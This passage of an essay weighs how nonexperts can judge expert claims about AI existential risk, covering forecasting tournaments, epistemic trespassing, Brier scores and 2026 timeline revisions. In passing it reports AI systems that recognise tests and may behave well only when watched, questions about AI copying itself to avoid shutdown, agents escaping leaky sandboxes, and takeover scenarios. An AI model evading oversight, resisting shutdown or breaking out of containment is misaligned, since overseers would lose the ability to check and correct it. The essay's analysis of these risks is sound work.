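The premises that nonexperts can check are often the ones that nobody disputes. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who appeared on the same podcast, argued that keeping a superintelligence under control forever is like building a perpetual motion machine. A nonexpert can confirm that perpetual motion is impossible, but the argument depends on whether the comparison is fair, which nobody can determine from physics.

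This seems to be a general pattern. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from the podcast to find the disagreements at the root of each dispute. Claims about causes made up 40% of these disagreements and forecasts 26%. Claims about present facts accounted for only 19%, although they made up 39% of the premises. So the guests mostly argued about what the facts would lead to. Across all AI topics, 76% of their conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, so a listener often hears only part of the argument. Language models sorted the claims and guessed at the missing premises, and human coders checked a sample of thirty speakers, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

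Some sceptical arguments are easier for nonexperts to check because they are about society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. Anyone who has watched an employer adopt new software has some relevant evidence. But that evidence is about the economy, and a system that breaks into other people's computers does not depend on their adopting it. Kapoor and his co-authors still take the danger seriously and want a broad range of defences against it.

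A nonexpert can also notice when an argument is irrelevant. Bender fears that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as discrimination. If it does, that is a reason to talk about extinction less, but it does not make extinction less likely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) adds that the distraction claim lacks empirical support.

### When predictions become checkable

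Some claims that nobody can check today become checkable later. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) listed as one premise of the argument for alarm that some AI systems would know that they were AI systems, and whether they were in training or in real use. This matters because a system that can recognise a test could behave well only while it is being tested. By 2026, company and government testers were reporting that leading models often considered whether they were being tested.

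Anyone can read those published results, although most readers still have to trust the people who ran the tests. The results support one step of the argument for alarm, which is that a model's goals are harder to determine when it recognises a test, because its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. They do not show that the models have hidden goals, since a model could suspect a test and still behave the same way outside it.

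A forecast can also be right about the direction in which AI is heading but wrong about how fast or how far it will go, a distinction Williams (2026) draws in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. A novice may be able to see that AI is doing more of the work of building its successors, as Amodei predicted, but this does not show that superintelligence will arrive within a year or two.

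### Eight weeks of argument

If studying the arguments could settle the dispute, capable people who studied both sides at length should end up closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research and also paid for the project, recommended many of them.

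Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, most of them moderated, in which each person had to summarise the other's views. They also forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

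| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence owed little to persuasion. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in an earlier, longer tournament had not materially changed the forecasts of either specialists or superforecasters, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

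Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each side could describe the other's arguments well. The sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The worried participants said that avoiding it would require many things to go right. Suppose disaster requires six failures, each 60% likely given the ones before. Its probability is then about 5%. But if survival requires six safeguards to hold, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, the probability of disaster is

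1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

or 47%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the real dispute is about which list better describes the world.

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that could be answered by 2030 and might bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

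A low starting estimate limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think she has more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that raises her estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already accounts for her whole 0.1%.

The deeper differences were about how to think about the future. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to use such arguments. Another replied that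 this may be true, but that long, complex arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

The groups were much closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive ability in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, and the median worried participant gave 40%. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Two people with very different forecasts could therefore recommend similar precautions to an official.

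The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the exercise is weak evidence of how argument affects undecided people. It also took place before three years of rapid progress in AI. But it is good evidence that the dispute does not persist simply because one side has never heard the other's case.

### With an afternoon to spare

A reader with an afternoon to spare is unlikely to settle a question that divided people after 80 hours of work, but she may well feel that she has. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event where Nate Soares argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physics teacher Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions.

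Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, 15 had known only a little about the subject. Nine of these raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. They also reported the largest gain in confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, the groups were small and Soares was reporting on the effect of his own talk. People who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again, so the experts' responses do not show that the argument is weak. Still, an hour made newcomers more confident about a question they had barely encountered, and a talk of the same length by LeCun might have lowered their estimates.

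Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless want people to judge the arguments for themselves. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the quality of argument "mostly speaks for itself". They have a point, because a Nobel laureate's endorsement does not make a bad argument better.

But a novice who looks only at the arguments is still relying on her own judgement in a field where she has no training. Goldman points out that novices do not know many of the objections to an expert's argument, or the replies to those objections. She may therefore find an argument unanswerable only because she has not come across the objections to it.

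Yudkowsky and Soares also use expert opinion to support their arguments. They cite Hinton's estimate that AI is more likely than not to kill everyone, and they treat the split among leading scientists as a sign that the field is immature. They concede that immaturity usually makes a technology safer. For example, physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were far from building a bomb. But Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is different because companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding how they work.

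A nonexpert can read one good statement of each side in an afternoon and find the premise they disagree on. She can check the claims that don't require expertise and note what each side says would change its mind. If she can't judge whether developers can control an AI system's goals, she can ask the narrower question of how much Hinton and LeCun each know about that.

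## Is the person expert in the matter at hand?

Christiano told his Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. No single field covers that claim. Checking it requires knowing how training shapes an AI system's behavior and how such systems behave when researchers test them. Estimating the date takes skill at forecasting. Judging whether a hostile system could seize enough computers, and whether the owners could get them back, takes knowledge of security. Judging whether companies and governments would notice in time and act takes knowledge of how institutions respond.

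Few people would have all five kinds of expertise. A speaker can be a world authority on one and a novice in the rest.

### What a prize certifies

*AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), an announcement by ACM SIGAI, the AI group of the society that gives the prize, credits Bengio, Hinton and LeCun with "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that made deep neural networks a critical part of computing. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave Hinton and John Hopfield the Nobel Prize "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Both prizes reward work on how networks learn, much of it decades old, and neither is evidence that the winners can foresee what hackers or parliaments will do.

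When the economist Friedrich Hayek accepted his Nobel, he worried that the prize confers "an authority which in economics no man ought to possess" (Hayek, 1974, *Banquet speech*). He thought this did no harm in the natural sciences, where a laureate mainly influences fellow experts, who soon correct him if he goes beyond his competence. Economists, he said, mainly influence politicians, journalists and the public, who cannot correct them. He was almost inclined to make laureates swear never to exceed their competence in public. Hinton's prize is in physics, but his AI warnings also go to this lay audience.

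Newspapers can use a scientist's prize to support a stronger claim than the scientist makes. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), an article about Hinton in the Danish paper B.T., has a headline that means "Nobel Prize-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years". The caption under Hinton's photograph quotes a much milder warning, that these systems are becoming cleverer than people and that we should really worry.

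### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) argues that listeners should doubt experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence, meaning enough of the field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. His main example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Studies found no such effects, and Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and careless science. Vitamin manufacturers paid for his campaign.

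Pauling crossed an obvious boundary, but trespassing is harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls *hybridized questions*, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, for example, draws on palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Estimating the probability of an AI takeover also requires more than one field, so anyone who gives a confident estimate from a single field is trespassing, whether the estimate is 90% or zero.

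Eminent people have long found it hard to resist making judgments outside their expertise. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates meets craftsmen whose success at their craft has convinced them that they are wise about everything important. Ballantyne adds that journalists now ask eminent people for such judgments. People judging outside their field also tend not to notice their mistakes, because they lack the knowledge needed to see them. And habits that work in one field feel as though they should work everywhere. In one study, researchers included this question among ordinary arithmetic problems: if a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, how old is the captain? About three-quarters of the children gave a number, and one who answered 36 said it was easy because he only had to add.

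Ballantyne considers three excuses for trespassing, and thinks that each is good only occasionally:

- The other field has nothing useful to offer. This works against astrology, but outsiders are poor judges of which fields are worthless.
- The speaker's own evidence settles the question. If it did, informed people would probably have stopped arguing.
- The speaker's skills carry over. They sometimes do. In a classic experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed. But skills usually help less as the new problem grows less like the old one.

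An expert who relies on the third excuse should have some record in the new field, just as Ballantyne wants to hear a classical pianist play jazz before accepting that he can.

Experts can also avoid the problem by learning the other field, answering only the part of the question that belongs to their own, or making their answer conditional on what other specialists find. Or they can ask a colleague from the other field to test their answer, which Ballantyne compares to getting a right of way across someone's land. He suspects that most important questions can't be answered without trespassing, so he would rather people did it with colleagues from the other fields.

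Some critics find this too protective of established fields. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gave particular groups the right to a piece of intellectual territory, and criticizes Ballantyne for ignoring the good that outsiders can do. The criticism has some force here because no profession is the undisputed authority on AI catastrophe. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but that they must also know when to defer, and to whom. Listeners can look for signs of this, such as a computer scientist citing security researchers' findings when talking about cyberattacks.

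### Trespassers on both sides

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports a common complaint among sceptics that many leading safety researchers do not write code and so are not qualified to judge the risk. The survey replies that people who cannot code can still understand the harm a system does. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) applied the same objection to AI researchers, pointing out that most do not work on safety and that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity.

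Hinton has often admitted the limits of his knowledge. "I'm not a policy guy," he said when he first went public (Fortune, 2023), and in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* he said that nobody really knows what will happen. In October 2026, however, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Such a body may be a good idea, but his work on neural networks is not evidence that governments could make it work.

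LeCun's claims span an equally wide range of subjects. According to Park, he said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, a subject close to his own field. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. That claim concerns safety engineering and whether companies will keep to the standards.

He could answer confidently from within his field if he could show that no machine will ever be clever enough to take over, since nobody would then need to ask about security or governments. But in Seoul he said that *current* AI is not clever enough. He also called for a completely new kind of system that understands the physical world and predicts what to do next. The shortcomings of today's models are therefore weak grounds for confidence about their successors.

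### Does inventing the method help?

The founders of deep learning may still deserve more weight than other scientists. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, argues that they do because they were right about something important when most of their colleagues were wrong. When they began, most AI researchers were trying to build intelligence out of symbols and rules. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun backed neural networks instead, and stuck with them from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s despite little progress.

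Hinton also traces his alarm to technical work. In dig.watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, he recalls trying to work out how analog computers could run large language models on 30 watts. He came to think that digital systems have an advantage over brains because many identical copies can train on different data and pool what they have learned. Seeing why that matters takes a good understanding of learning algorithms. The argument supports the claim that machines could learn better than people, but not the claims that they would seek power or that nobody could stop them.

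Hinton's public case on those later steps is much simpler. In *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, an online discussion that began when he won the Nobel Prize, one participant summarized his arguments as saying that making something much smarter than us, without knowing how to control it, might go badly. Any informed person could make that argument. Another participant took Hinton's worry as evidence that the concern "isn't silly", which is a much weaker claim than that it is correct.

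*Against Conflating Expertise* goes further and compares the pioneers to a mechanic who serviced Gutenberg's printing press, who would not have been the best guide to how printing would change Europe. It favors listening to a historian such as Yuval Noah Harari instead. A reader asked for other inventions whose consequences outsiders had foreseen better than the inventors. The reply was that the novelist Wilkie Collins had thought of mutually assured destruction before any physicist. One novelist's good guess is little reason to trust novelists or historians as a group.

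Even the essay in the pioneers' favour includes reservations. They chose neural networks because these resembled the brain, which is probably not why the networks work so well. They have also fallen behind the people who build the newest models, and they did not foresee how quickly AI would advance. The essay supports giving them more weight than most other sources, but giving any individual less weight on this question than on most others.

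LeCun worked in Hinton's research group, Bengio assisted LeCun at Bell Labs, and all three backed neural networks early. This history earns LeCun as much credit as Hinton, so it cannot help a novice choose between their views on AI risk. It is, however, a good answer to anyone who claims that no serious scientist is worried.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Building AI may not make someone an expert on its dangers, and the researchers who dismiss those dangers may never have studied them. Severin Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. He defined experts generously, requiring only graduate coursework or a year's professional experience. Two-thirds of the participants were academics and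 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, more like a new species than a piece of software.

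Field reports that 78% agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (his detailed results give 77%). This is weaker evidence of a consensus than it seems, because 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since 77 + 43 = 120, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Some may have meant only that worrying about disasters is part of a researcher's job.

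He then compared these opinions with what people knew. One of his test concepts was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. That is a weak link:

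0.23² ≈ 0.05

In other words, familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have a reason to read about it. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because it is their job, and many presumably chose the job because they were worried. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, while the academics averaged 3.27. Ten such researchers could produce much of a correlation this weak, so looking at the academics alone would be more informative. People can also have an idea without knowing the term for it. Few respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, but 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation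 and control.

In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each person a short passage to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a neutral magazine article about AI. If ignorance were keeping people calm, the warnings should have made them more concerned, but he found no significant effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

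The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Each group seems to be a little weak in the other's subject, as one would expect when a question spans two fields.

### A rule for listeners

A reader can deal with most of this by taking a warning or reassurance one claim at a time. For each claim, the reader can ask what competence it needs and whether the speaker has shown it.

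Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, also judges Coxon's claims separately in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Coxon had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus defends Coxon against personal attacks and thinks he is well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but considers some of his other claims speculative or outside his expertise. The same rule applies to Marcus, because his assurance that Cooper's viewers need not worry about that scenario is also a forecast about AI, security and governments.

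| Claim | Competence it needs | Has the speaker shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: digital networks can pool what they learn | How models are trained | Yes |
| Hinton: the world needs a body to contain AI | How institutions respond | No |
| LeCun: developers can fine-tune models to avoid dangerous answers | How models are trained and how they behave under test | Yes on training, but testers are better placed to judge how well it works |
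| LeCun: OpenAI's agents escaped through leaky sandboxes | Computer security | Not by his prize, though an investigator with the logs could check |
| Coxon: what people inside the companies think | Having worked with them | Yes, for about three years |
| Coxon: humanity may be gone in five years | All five | No |

A "no" in the last column means that the speaker's reputation adds little to the argument, though the claim may still be true. The listener should look for someone else who can judge the claim. The speaker can help by naming a specialist who has checked it.

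Levy would object that a novice who does this sorting is herself judging matters she does not understand. She may indeed miss a competence that an insider would have thought of, but recognizing that a question is about computer security is easier than answering it. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges and jurors can often catch a trespassing witness by looking at credentials and track record, and that a witness cannot escape the charge just by adding that he is not speaking as an expert. By that standard, Hinton's remark that he is not a policy guy does not excuse a confident opinion on policy.

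Forecasting skill is the hardest kind of expertise for listeners to check from a biography. The best evidence is how a person's earlier forecasts turned out. Neither a Turing Award nor a senior job at an AI company shows that someone forecasts well.

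## Have the people who warn been right before?

A person's *track record* is the share of their past checkable claims on the same kind of question that proved right, considered alongside how confident they were in each claim. Few prominent speakers on AI have a track record that anyone could score. Most of them make predictions in interviews, without dates or probabilities, so admirers and opponents can each cite the predictions that support their own view of the speaker.

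### How to score a forecast

Anyone can score a claim that has a deadline, a stated probability and an outcome both sides would recognise. "AI will transform medicine" has none of these. Judging a speaker's record also requires counting all of their claims, including the failures, because anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right.

The *Brier score* turns such a list into a single number. It is the average squared difference between the probability given for each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

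Suppose Ann and Tom forecast the same ten events. Ann gives each a 95% chance, Tom gives each a 70% chance, and seven of them happen.

Ann: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.27

Tom: (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

Both expected all ten events to happen, and seven did. But Ann scored worse than she would have by saying 50% every time, because her three confident misses hurt her score more than her seven confident hits helped it.

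The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about twenty years and found that the famous ones were, if anything, less accurate than their less famous colleagues. The experts also did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes. The paper expresses hope that AI researchers would do better, because long-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular.

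### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made one of the few predictions by a prominent figure that included a date. At a 2016 conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that Bengio was on the same stage and that nobody objected.

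Gans separates Hinton's prediction about reading scans, which was within his expertise, from his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, which was not. The advice was bad, because the United States still has a severe shortage of radiologists even though their number has grown by about 10% since then. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time, and the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Radiologists need five or six years of specialist training, so if hospitals had stopped training them in 2016, the shortage would now be much worse.

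The prediction itself was more accurate. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* credits Hinton with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds physicians' performance. But most of these programs look for a single condition in a single type of image, as Gans points out, so a radiologist would need dozens of them for a day's work. A fair scorer would call the five-year version wrong and the ten-year version partly right. If "completely obvious" meant 95% confidence, the five-year version gets a Brier score of 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, though he still thought he had the direction right (The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*).

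He overlooked the institutions that slow the adoption of new tools. That is a good reason to discount his forecasts about jobs, but a weaker reason to discount his fear of a takeover, since a hostile AI would not wait for those institutions to approve it.

Hinton's great success was his early work on neural networks. Even a trainee doctor who complained in The New Republic about his radiology prediction credited that work with setting off today's explosion in AI. The success is hard to score, because it was one long bet with no date or probability attached. People also hear from Hinton because his bet succeeded. Few have heard of the researchers who devoted their careers to projects that now look like dead ends, such as Cyc, which the economist Robin Hanson once praised. Hinton's success is evidence of good judgement about how machines learn, but it is weak evidence of whether he can predict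 when something will happen.

### Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and by 2022 he was describing human extinction as virtually certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than one from any other intelligent person who had studied the subject at length. Garfinkel's clearest examples came from Yudkowsky's early writing.

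| Date | What Yudkowsky expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet, "no later than 2010" | It did not arrive |
| 2001 | His small institute would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would find a key insight and write an AI that improved its own code and soon outgrew human control | The leading AI systems have needed vast amounts of computing power and data, though a sudden jump could still come |

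Garfinkel thought these showed a tendency to make dramatic predictions with too much confidence. He considered the first especially relevant because it closely resembles what Yudkowsky now says about AI.

Garfinkel also admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples. Reflecting on the debate later, he explained that he had used the ones that came to mind first and had not really shown how to weigh them against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject. A list of someone's wrong predictions, without a count of the correct ones, can show that he is sometimes confidently wrong but not how often.

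Yudkowsky's defenders objected that he was only about twenty when he made the first two forecasts, that he had called the second "only a guess", and that he had long ago disowned everything he wrote before 2002. The forecasts he disowned are still part of his record, but it is a good sign if a forecaster can say what went wrong. Yudkowsky has since written that in 1999 he did not yet know to attach probabilities to his predictions.

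The safety researcher Richard Ngo made a better objection, replying to Garfinkel that a mixed record is "the price of entry" in a new field and that most other people have a clean one only because they have never made a bold claim. Ngo would adjust Yudkowsky's figures for overconfidence but still take his ideas very seriously. He also pointed out that many people who study AI risk had moved towards Yudkowsky's view over the previous decade, but their agreement doesn't show that his predictions came true.

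Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but answered that people still need to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Another participant pointed out that if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction can make a difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the figure is 50%, it can make a difference in one out of two. Ngo's argument is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but an official dividing a budget between AI and pandemics needs a reliable number, and Yudkowsky's record gives little reason to use his estimate.

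### What the sceptics got wrong

Sceptics have made confident mistakes too. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a system trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it. Language models were answering such questions correctly little more than a year later. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would make great advances in mathematics, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and appeared to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

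Many AI researchers made the same mistake as Marcus. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. But such mistakes are a stronger reason to doubt someone whose reassurance depends on what AI cannot do. LeCun argues that current systems are too limited to take over, and he has already been wrong about how long such a limit would last.

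Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company heads were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. What they promised in six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to like this result, but he also lists his own forecasting errors. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% in September.

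Forecasters have underestimated AI progress in some areas but not others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by about 20 percentage points. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. It is too early to judge Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years, and he has since softened it.

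Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, may have the best record among the people who warn. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, an essay presenting his next scenario, calls the first a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. This is a friendly reviewer's impression, which is less reliable than a score, but few other people wrote down such specific predictions so early.

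### The 2022 tournament

Track records are easiest to compare when everyone answers the same questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Both the superforecasters and the specialists had given low probabilities to what happened in AI.

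| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
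| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on all four questions, but still far off. On the Olympiad question, the specialists had a Brier score of about 0.84 and the superforecasters about 0.95 (lower is better).

A separate series of forecasting contests, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, had a similar result. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine learning researchers had improved.

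Yet over all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, the specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their better results on AI may reflect a general expectation of rapid progress as well as knowledge of the subject.

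Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in the tournament, much like Tetlock's political experts, failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared people's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. So superforecasters' general skill does not prove that their low estimates of AI risk are right, and the specialists' better AI forecasts do not support higher ones. However, thirty-eight questions over about three years are a small sample, and a link might still appear when the next large batch of outcomes arrives in 2030.

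### Moving dates in 2026

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts of when AI will reach certain abilities. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change.

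In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. They moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

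Other forecasters moved in the same direction. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive within a year. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected more revised forecasts and noted that Christiano now thought a takeover was possible within six to twelve months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. METR estimated how much AI speeds up AI research, but its estimate does not show that an AI that excels at AI research would soon become superhuman at everything else. That might require data from other fields that is slow to collect. Anyone who already expected progress to stall once AI excelled at AI research has no reason to change their mind because of the estimate.

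Good forecasters revise their estimates when the evidence changes, so the revisions don't count against anyone. But a scorer has to weight each forecast by how long it stood. Otherwise, someone who keeps revising until the last moment will seem to have been right. Readers should also treat a date that has moved by a year or more in three months as tentative, since it could easily move again.

The new forecasts are easy to check. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. The outcome will be little evidence of their skill, because a 50% forecast gets a Brier score (a standard measure of forecast error) of 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

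### From capabilities to catastrophe

A good record of predicting what AI can do supports only part of a warning. Kokotajlo's record is a reason to listen to him about when AI will be able to do research by itself, but nobody has a record of predicting whether such a system would turn against people.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no forecaster can give a skeptic good reason to accept a particular probability of extinction from AI. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. Astronomers have never observed a globally catastrophic asteroid strike, but they can estimate the chance of one from thousands of smaller impacts because they can model how the size of impacts relates to their frequency. Nobody has a comparable model of AI, so forecasters have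 to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differed widely in the 2022 tournament. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

They argue that a forecaster can't rely on a good record with other questions either. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overstate the probability of a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two answered different sets of questions, reliably identifying the better one by Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts.

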